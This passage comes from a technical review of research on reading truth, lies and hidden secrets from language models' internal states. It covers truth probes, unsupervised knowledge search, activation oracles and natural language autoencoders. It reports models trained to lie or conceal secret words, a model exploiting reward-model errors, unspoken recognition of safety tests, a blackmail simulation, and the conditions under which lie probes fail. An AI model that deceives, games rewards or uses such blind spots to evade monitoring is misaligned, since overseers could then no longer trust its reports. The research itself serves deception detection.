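In trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the difference between the states produced by the two prompts at token $t$ shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference falls to a quarter of its size between the 100th and the 1,000th token. In untrained networks $\alpha$ was only 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the difference shrink faster. Adding a bias towards the prompt to the attention scores stopped or reversed the decline, which supports the idea that attention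 causes it.

Humans had written the text that followed both prompts, so it contained no trace of either. When a model writes its own replies, it can preserve an instruction in the text by following it. For example, a conversation in French tends to stay in French. This may be why the decline follows a different pattern in real conversations. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levels off after some time and that reminders of the goal reduce it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer work by Robinette and colleagues in which models of several architectures followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. In *DIAL* (2026), changing the hidden state at every token preserved a requested concept over ten turns better than a prompt given once at the start.

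Distance from an instruction also affects how well a probe can detect it. When Dong, Liu and colleagues tested for an injected instruction anywhere earlier in the context, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the latest tool result. The signal also weakened as the model wrote its response. On new combinations of task, attack and system prompt, the best layer reached 0.976 just before the response, 0.935 after the written reasoning and 0.794 after the model issued its next command. Comparing layers is therefore fair only if the probe reads them all at the same distance from the instruction.

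Information can also reach the position where the model needs it and still go unused. In 2024, Taiming Lu and colleagues reported that models with long contexts encoded where in the prompt a needed fact was, but often failed to use that information in their answers.

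## Truth probes in models that answer falsely

To find the true answer when a model answers falsely, an experimenter needs a probe that reports what is true, not just one that detects an instruction to lie. The experimenter can train this probe only on questions with known answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why such training may produce a probe that reports something other than the truth.

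Christiano and colleagues describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose forecast videos look good. In some of these sequences, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so it still shows a diamond. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting such facts out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge."

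The obvious approach is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple situations that people can check. But a reporter that translates the predictor's representation of the diamond into an answer would get every training question right, and so would one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two disagree only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and the training data contains no such cases. If people mislabel some examples, training favours the second reporter, because it reproduces their mistakes.

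Results from a linear probe on a language model are similarly ambiguous. On questions that the model answers truthfully, a probe can succeed by detecting either what is true or what the model is about to output.

### Models that are wrong only for Bob

To find out which of the two a probe learns, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models that make systematic errors on cue. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 models. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a plausible but mistaken rule when it contained "Bob".

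In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 23 + 45, he calls 78 true and 68 false. In a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

If Bob always gave the opposite of the truth, his name and his answer would together determine the true answer, as in the XOR example. But Bob also correctly rejects 50 as the sum of 23 and 45, so his "False" could mean that the proposed sum is correct or that it is wrong in some other way.

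The researchers trained linear probes at every layer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. To score a probe, they calculated how much of the performance gap between the two characters it recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the probe's AUROC for the true answers to Bob's questions. The ceiling comes from a probe trained on true labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, both at the last layer. A score of 0 means the probe is no more informative about the truth than Bob's answers are, and a score of 1 means it is as informative as Alice's answers.

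The best method used contrast pairs. The model processes each question twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False" (or whichever two answers the task allows), and a logistic probe takes both resulting states as input. After training on Alice's prompts, this probe recovered 89% of the gap on Bob's. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a case where people can check only easy answers. It still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. A logistic probe that used only the end of the prompt recovered 68%.

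The researchers also built a detector that needed no examples of false answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs on a new question departed from that pattern. Their best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Scores were lower, between 0.69 and 0.90, on the three tasks in which the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, so the detector was responding to more than his name.

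### Why middle layers transferred best

Probes on the earliest layers picked up little signal of any kind. On Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's mistaken answer. An experimenter can't avoid this problem by choosing the layer with the best score on Alice's prompts, because probes on middle and later layers both do well on those prompts.

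Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed the Earliest Informative Layer rule. Let $A_\ell$ be the AUROC of the probe at layer $\ell$ on new examples of the kind it was trained on, and $A_{\max}$ the highest such score at any layer. The informative layers are

$$\mathcal I = \{\ell : A_\ell - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(A_{\max} - 0.5)\},$$

and the rule selects the earliest of them. If the best layer scores 0.98, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.48 = 0.956$. A probe with a score of 0.96 at layer 10 would then be preferable to one with 0.98 at layer 25. If no layer does better than chance, the set is empty and the rule falls back on the middle layer.

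The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but the researchers based it partly on how well probes had transferred at different depths in these same models, which may make their recovery figures somewhat optimistic.

### The truth in the last layer

Late probes might fail because the model has overwritten the truth with Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues tested this by training a new probe on last-layer states from Bob's own prompts, with the true answers as labels. On hard questions held out from the probe's training, its AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the same kind of probe on Alice's prompts. If the states had contained only Bob's answer, the score should have been close to the floor of 0.53.

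A linear probe can still read the truth at the last layer, just before the model outputs a false answer. However, a probe trained on Alice's prompts fails to transfer late in the network.

A two-dimensional sketch shows how both results can hold. Let $t$ be $+1$ if a statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and let $a$ be the model's planned answer, coded in the same way. Suppose that the state at some layer is

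$$h = (\sigma t,\; \rho a),$$

where $\sigma$ and $\rho$ are the strengths of the two features. In Alice's prompts $a = t$, so every state is either $(\sigma,\rho)$ or $(-\sigma,-\rho)$. A probe that takes the difference between the average "true" state and the average "false" state points along $(\sigma,\rho)$. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights finds the same direction, because no training state departs from that line.

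When Bob is wrong, $a = -t$, and the probe's score is

$$(\sigma,\rho)\cdot(\sigma t,\,-\rho t) = (\sigma^2-\rho^2)\,t.$$

The score has the correct sign only if the truth is the stronger feature. The table uses invented strengths for a true statement that Bob is about to call false.

| Layer | Strength of truth $\sigma$ | Strength of planned answer $\rho$ | Score of Alice's probe | Probe reports |
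|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | True |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 3 | True |
| 28 | 2 | 3 | −5 | False |

The truth is equally strong in every row. A new probe trained at layer 28 on Bob's prompts, where his answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, would learn to ignore the second coordinate and classify every statement correctly. The sketch also suggests that the earliest informative layer is a good choice because the truth is already readable there and the planned answer is still weak. Real states have thousands of dimensions, so other differences between the two kinds of prompt may also contribute to the failures.

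The new probe cannot serve as a lie detector in practice, because training it requires the true answers in the situations where the model is untrustworthy.

### Searching for the truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to avoid the need for labels. It relies on the idea that a model's beliefs should be consistent: if "Yes" is the right answer to a question, "No" must be wrong. Let $x^+$ be the question followed by "Yes", $x^-$ the question followed by "No", and $p$ the probability that the probe assigns to each being true. CCS looks for the linear probe that minimises the sum, over all questions, of

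$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises pairs of probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of assigning one half to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize this loss by tracking a property other than truth. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ makes both terms zero. A linear probe may not be able to express every such property, but the loss does not favor truth over the others it can express.

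Their experiments suggest that CCS finds whichever property is most prominent in the states. In one, they asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to half the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes perfectly separated the prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed". In another experiment, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The second failure is closer to the problem with the diamond, because a person's beliefs are as consistent under negation as the truth is.

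Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, found a partial remedy. They group similar states and normalise each group separately, which removes features like the added word. On prompts with random words, this raised the average accuracy of CCS in Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.94. They could not reproduce another of Farquhar and colleagues' results, in which the prompt only implied a character's opinion. They acknowledge that their method does not separate what a model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing.

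In the quirky models, CCS rarely followed Bob's mistaken answers, but it was less accurate overall. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Training it on all the questions, including Bob's, lowered its recovery to 15%, even though one would expect CCS to benefit from the extra questions because it needs no labels.

CCS also depended heavily on the wording of the prompts. In Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap with a single template but nothing with a random mixture of ten or more. Ending the mixed prompts with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", raised this to 52%. The ordinary logistic probe recovered slightly more with the mixture (70%) than with one template (63%). In this model, varied wording mainly harmed the unsupervised methods.

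### Answers that change late in the network

The quirky models learned their errors through fine-tuning, but a prompt alone can have a similar effect. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave ordinary models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task before each new question. In some prompts, all the examples had wrong labels, with one class consistently labelled as another. The models copied this error more often as the number of examples grew.

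The researchers used the logit lens to read a prediction from every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. After a "critical layer", which was nearly the same for all tasks in a given model, accuracy rose when the examples were right and fell when they were wrong.

When the examples in its prompt had wrong labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, averaged 37.4% accuracy on 14 tasks. Switching off every layer after the 16th raised this to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers gave 47.6%, and switching off only the feed-forward steps gave 38.0%. Some of the late heads attended to earlier examples of the same class and copied their wrong labels. Removing five such heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and wrong labels by 38.9% on average. The benefit of stopping at an earlier layer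 varied between models, and in the larger GPT-NeoX it was less than one percentage point. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping early helped with harmful contexts on most of its datasets.

The late decline in accuracy shows only that the model's prediction changed. The correct label could still be present, as the truth was in Bob's last layer. The middle layers also don't contain a clean copy of the right answer that the logit lens can read, because 47.7% is still well below the 65.5% that GPT-J reached with correct examples.

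Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, traced how an explicit instruction to lie changes the answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They blocked attention between chosen positions and measured how well the model still lied. Information about the subject of the question moved into the formatting tokens before the answer at around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie followed at around layers 11 and 12. The result then moved to the last position at around layer 13. Yang and colleagues' honest and lying paths began to separate shortly before these layers in the same model. Disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary error rate.

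Long and colleagues argue that the factual signal persists when a model is instructed to lie, and that later layers only select the opposite word. Their probes can't test this because the probes predicted the instructed answer rather than the truth. The control experiment with Bob supports the idea much better, though it used different models.

Errors that a model makes without an instruction or incentive to answer falsely are harder to interpret, since the model may not represent the right answer at all. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to detect steps that introduce false or unsupported claims into a model's written reasoning. Probes on intermediate layers worked best, but those on very shallow layers did nearly as well. The researchers suggest that later tokens receive information that deeper layers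 formed at earlier tokens. However, attention in a shallow layer has no access to deeper states, so this information could reach that layer only through the words the model had already written.

### Four kinds of lie at two depths

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a deeper probe beats a shallow one on every kind of lie, as it should if the truth always becomes easier to read up to the middle of the network. They used Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of false statements that models produced themselves. They trained probes on other examples of deception, at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. For comparison, they trained a separate probe within each test set. The table gives AUROCs.

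| The lie | Transferred logistic probe, 20% depth | Transferred logistic probe, 66% depth | Probe trained within the set, 20% depth | Probe trained within the set, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
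| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two kinds of lie, worse for the third and about the same for the fourth. The researchers suggest that in harmful contexts, deeper layers may lose the surface features that reveal a lie. But probes trained within each set did slightly better at the deeper layer, which counts against this explanation. As with Bob, lies and honest answers are separable in the states, but a probe trained on other data does not separate them.

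The comparison has more possible confounds than Mallen and colleagues' control experiment. The probes trained within each set read the states after an added question, "Was your last response deceptive?", and that question may make the lie easier to detect. The probes could also be picking up any other difference between the two groups of answers.

The probe with an AUROC of 0.13 did find a signal, since reversing its ranking would give 0.87. In this model, the direction that marks ordinary fabrications points the opposite way when the model denies dangerous knowledge. Without labelled examples of such denials, an experimenter would not know to reverse the ranking. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a feature shared by all deception might not exist, and that simpler kinds of deception are likely to rely on separate mechanisms.

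A probe can also rank lies correctly and still miss them if its alarm threshold does not transfer. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a probe that scored 0.967 at ranking denials of hazardous knowledge but flagged none of them. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

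### Censored models

Researchers caused most of the lies described so far by fine-tuning or instructing a model, and such lies may be unusually easy to detect. Mallen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which adds a small correction to the existing weights and may leave the original knowledge largely intact. When they updated all the weights instead, recovery by the best probe fell from 76% to 69%.

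In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied falsehoods that commercial developers trained into their models. Open models from Chinese companies often refuse to discuss topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or Falun Gong, or say false things about them. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. The researchers collected 90 test questions that Qwen3-32B often answered falsely, and more than 1,500 facts that a good set of answers should contain.

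They compared ways to detect false answers in Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. They trained the linear probes on pairs of conversations that contained the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In one conversation the user had asked for accurate information, and in the other for false information. Although no training example concerned censorship, the probes could distinguish true from false answers on the censored topics.

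The researchers also tried a prompt that showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. This prompt performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. It beat the probe for Qwen3-32B and did about as well for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, though the probe took much less compute to run. Fine-tuning the models on general examples of honesty slightly improved the prompted judgments of the smaller model but not those of the larger one.

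To get the facts themselves, the researchers used prompting and fine-tuning. Three methods worked most reliably:

- omitting the chat format and having the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question
- placing 16 truthful question-and-answer examples before the question
- fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated topics

With the third method, the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed over ten answers rose from 26% to 73%, although no method eliminated false answers. The fine-tuning data did not mention the censored topics, so the additional facts must already have been stored in the model. Ordinary chat examples in the prompt also made the answers more truthful, so part of the effect may come from weakening the censorship instead of encouraging honesty.

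These results show that the model's weights encode the facts, but not that the hidden states contain them while the model gives a censored answer, because a different prompt or altered weights produce different states. The probe does use the states from the censored answer, but it indicates only whether the statement is likely to be false. Learning what happened in 1989 from those states would require a method that gives more detail, such as activation oracles, which answer questions about hidden states in words.

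The first two methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but the researchers did not test probes on them. Most of the evidence on truth probes comes from models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Within that range, probes seem to work better on larger models. Recovery in the quirky models increased with the capability of the base model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise deceptive arguments. The probes' accuracy was at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% in models with more than 7 billion.

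Size does not help if the model has no conflicting belief for a probe to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models with equally hostile behaviour, one that hides its hostility and one that generates justifications for it. The probes detected the first in 96% of cases but largely missed the second. The paper attributes this failure to the second model's lack of internal conflict.

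### Choosing a layer in advance

Most of these studies point to the middle of the network or somewhat later, but they track different things.

| Study | What it tracked | Models | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Transfer of truth probes to untruthful prompts | Eight models, 410 million to 12 billion parameters | Best in the middle layers |
| Halawi and colleagues | Accuracy of predictions after wrong examples | GPT-J | Diverges between layers 13 and 14 of 28 (about 50%) |
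| Huan and colleagues | A direction associated with lying | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weak up to layer 10 of 32, variable up to layer 15 (47%), then steady |
| Long and colleagues | The instructed answer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Peaks near layer 14 of 32 (44%) and layer 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Boxo and colleagues | Deceptive arguments | Llama and Qwen models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Peaks in the middle layers, then declines slightly |
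| Lu and colleagues | Errors in written reasoning | Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Best at intermediate layers, by a small margin |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Transfer to four kinds of lie | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 66% better for two kinds, 20% for one, no clear difference for one |
| Casademunt and colleagues | False answers on censored topics | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Chose layer 47 of 64 (73%) and layer 20 of 36 (56%) |

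Some of these depths were chosen by searching. Casademunt and colleagues tried every layer and ten wordings of the training instructions, and evaluated them partly on answers to ten development questions about censored topics. Moustafa and colleagues chose their two depths in advance, but their results don't cover the depths between them or beyond 66%. High accuracy at a single layer can also be due to chance. In *The Geometry of Lies*, one probe's accuracy on denials of hazardous knowledge was 0.910 at layer 40 but only 0.745 at layer 36 and 0.757 at layer 44.

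The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion about a probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B. For one probe, the standard selection procedure picked layer 4. The researchers considered this unusually early, so they used role-play data to choose layer 22 instead. The change raised the probe's AUROC from 0.645 to 0.862 on one test and lowered it from 0.520 to 0.170 on another.

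*HalluTracer* (2026) avoids having to choose one layer by averaging the probe scores from all of them. It uses the average to predict whether a model's answer will be truthful before the model writes it. In all 18 conditions tested, averaging beat the single layer that had looked best in training, by between 0.55 and 5.15 points of AUROC. For a model that lies, averaging could give the wrong verdict if late probes follow the planned answer. In the two-dimensional sketch, the scores 4, 3 and −5 add up to 2, but one more late layer with a score of −5 would make the total negative.

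## Translating hidden states into words

A truth probe can flag a censored answer as false but can't supply the missing facts, and the experimenter has to choose in advance which property to look for. A decoder that writes sentences could do more. Researchers introduced two such decoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, within six months of each other, and both are language models.

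### Asking questions about a hidden state

An activation oracle receives hidden states from another model, the target, and a question about them in ordinary words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle is a copy of its target with further training.

The target first processes a prompt, and the researchers save its hidden states $v_1,\dots,v_K$ at $K$ positions after one layer. The oracle then processes a prompt of its own, which contains the layer number, $K$ question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" In the open models, the researchers add one saved state at each placeholder after the oracle's second layer:

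$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own state at that placeholder. The remaining layers run as usual, and the oracle writes its answer. The formula keeps only the direction of each saved state, so a massive activation on the target's first token doesn't give that token's state more weight than the others.

The oracle was trained on a million examples. In 600,000 of them, it had to predict the text just before or after the saved states. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive or a statement true. The last 64,000 were questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it specified. All the saved states came from the original target rather than a fine-tuned copy, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its depth.

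The main tests used copies fine-tuned to conceal information. Some gave hints about a word, such as "moon", but never said it. Some followed an instruction that appeared in the prompt only in base64 encoding, without revealing it. Others answered as if the user were a man, or a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, while the best earlier method that examines a model's internals did so 4% of the time. For the encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle identified the gender in about 97% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

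### How depth affects the answers

Karvonen and colleagues also asked the same questions about states from different depths. On yes-or-no questions about ordinary text, the oracles did well at 25%, 50% and 75% depth, and at 33% and 66%, which they had not been trained on. They did much worse at 0% and 10%. The researchers suggest this is because these early layers contain less of the relevant information and the oracles had not been trained on them.

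The first reason can apply only to individual positions, because of the data processing inequality. These tests used a single position near the end of the text, and attention may have brought little information there from the rest of the text after only a layer or two. The second reason is just as plausible, since 33% and 66% fall within the range of depths the oracle was trained on, while 0% and 10% fall outside it. Training an oracle on the earliest layers would help separate the two explanations.

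On all three kinds of secret, the oracles did better at 50% depth than at 75%. They were trained on both depths, so unfamiliarity with the later layers probably doesn't explain the gap. Late states may instead be increasingly devoted to the next token. A model that is keeping a secret is about to write a hint or a refusal, so the secret may be harder to read from its late states, much as truth probes on late layers followed Bob's planned answer.

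However, the middle layer does not have an advantage in every model. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated the secret-word test at every layer of four models.

| Model | Layers where the oracle could read the word | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | About 10 to 21 of 42 | 24–50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 to 32 of 36 | 25–89% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31 to 59 of 62 | 50–95% |
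| Qwen3.6-27B | About 37 to 58 of 64 | 58–91% |

In Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time at 75% depth and 6% at 50%, the reverse of the earlier result. Karvonen and colleagues had used Gemma-2-9B for the word and gender tests, and in that model the word stops being readable around the middle. A shift towards the next token may contribute to the loss, but it doesn't explain why the word fades at 50% depth in one model and remains readable to 95% in another.

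The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B did no better than chance at any layer before 28, even though it had trained on states from layer 16, so unfamiliar layers don't explain every early failure. Fine-tuning had put the secret into the weights, so the first layers may not yet have written it into the residual stream. Or they may have written it in a form the oracle could not put into words.

### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

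Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, designed a decoder that, unlike an oracle, needs no question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes a hidden state and another tries to rebuild the state from the description.

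The first model, the verbaliser $V$, is a copy of the target that receives a single hidden state $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor $R$, is a copy of the target's layers up to the one that produced $h$. It receives only the description. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(\cdot\mid h).$$

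The researchers report the share of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal L/\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average state. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

Untrained copies of the target produce nonsense when they receive a hidden state this way. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and guess which features of each a language model would use to predict the next word. They first trained both models on these guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded lower error, then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network.

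A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. If 1% of the variance is due to an instruction to answer falsely, omitting that instruction from every description lowers the score by only about 0.01. A feature can therefore strongly affect the model's behaviour even though training does little to make the verbaliser mention it.

In one experiment, the researchers tested whether the model used the information mentioned in a description. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the description of one state in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt the state from each version. When they added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's own state at that position, it gave odd answers more often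 than when they added a random vector. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic used the autoencoder to check whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so in its written output. The researchers generated descriptions of the states at 50 random positions in each response and counted the response as showing recognition if any description referred to an evaluation. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

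Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never stated a suspicion during that test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for conversations with real users.

One description in 50 is enough to flag a response, so these figures do not measure how strongly or how often the model represents being tested. If the positions were independent and 0.35% of descriptions met the criterion, 16% of responses would be flagged, since $1-(1-0.0035)^{50}\approx 0.16$. The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail simulation, it flagged fewer responses than a plain reading of the text did.

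Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changed as expected. They computed a direction from the difference between prompts that mentioned testing and prompts that did not. Adding it to the model's states raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use, the rate fell or stayed the same. They recommend the measure for comparing conditions, not for estimating how confident the model is that it faces a test.

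They also used the autoencoder to look for a hidden motivation in a variant of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. An AI agent with the autoencoder identified this motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. This autoencoder used a layer just before the model's midpoint. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned its specific biases but not the reward-model errors behind them.

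The descriptions contain many false statements about the text, including invented quotations. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names and details, and statements that recur at neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. The verbaliser also generates about 500 tokens for each state, so describing every position becomes impractical for texts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens.

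### Recovering the text or reading a conclusion

Suppose a model has been told to answer falsely and is about to deny that Tokyo is in Japan. An oracle reports that the model represents Tokyo as being in Japan. The oracle may have found that fact in the hidden state. But by the injectivity theorem, the state also identifies the question, so the oracle may instead have recovered the question and supplied Tokyo's location from its own weights.

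Researchers call this second route text inversion. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) argue that text inversion explains many of the Qwen3 oracles' apparent successes. They also found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. The training encourages text inversion, since six in ten examples train the oracles to produce the text around the saved states.

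More prompts to the same unaltered model cannot resolve the ambiguity. Let $s$ be the text so far, $h$ the hidden state, and $c$ whatever the model has concluded. If the weights are fixed, $s$ determines both $h$ and $c$, so

$$I(c;h\mid s)=0.$$

Once we know the text, the state adds no information about the conclusion, so a sufficiently capable decoder could work out the correct answer from the text alone. To rule this out, an experimenter has to vary something other than the text, such as the target's weights, or change the target's states directly.

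The same problem applies to the findings about suspicion. Safety tests often look like tests, and the verbaliser is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it may recognise one from a rough impression of the text, even though it can't reproduce a long transcript in 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than a state contains, but speculate that this is less likely than if it had the full transcript, because it receives only one state. Their experiment with the added direction is better evidence because it altered the states themselves. It shows that the verbaliser responds to that direction, but not that the unaltered model had identified the situation as a test.

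A team that includes Karvonen has tried to reduce text inversion in oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes training on text that the target generated and choosing questions that an oracle can't answer just by recovering nearby text. The changes modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and false answers.

### Same text, different secrets

Torrielli and colleagues gave the same prompts to 20 copies of each target model, each with a different secret word in its weights, so the hidden states could vary while the text stayed the same. An oracle given only the text would receive identical input for all 20 copies and could be right at most one time in 20. The four oracles named the correct word in 22% to 43% of their written answers, so they must have used information in the hidden states that was not in the text.

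The same control works for autoencoders. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), three copies of one model, each with a different secret word, processed identical text. A verbaliser trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each copy.

Karvonen and colleagues used a similar test with 100 fictional people. They fine-tuned the targets on facts such as each person's favourite food, then gave the targets only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. Oracles for the open models identified the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores may be low because the facts were not clearly present in the states. The fine-tuned targets answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

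The encoded instruction is a weaker control because the code is in the prompt, and an oracle might recover and decode it. The hidden-motivation audit is also ambiguous because its verbaliser began as a copy of the altered Haiku model, so its weights contained knowledge of the reward-model errors. A description that mentions those errors could come from those weights instead of the hidden state.

The task may be too easy even with a clean control. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's states in ways simple tools can detect. A decoder may therefore pick up a constant trace of the secret rather than a conclusion about the current prompt. To weaken such traces, the fine-tuning data for the word and gender tests was 90% ordinary chat.

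### Oracles with blind spots

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle reads a secret-keeping model worse after training on that model's own states. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give clues about one of five words without saying the word, and trained a separate oracle on each copy's states.

An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word exactly in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret did so in 71% of cases, and those trained on a copy with the same secret in only 35%. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability but still gave "moon" a higher one.

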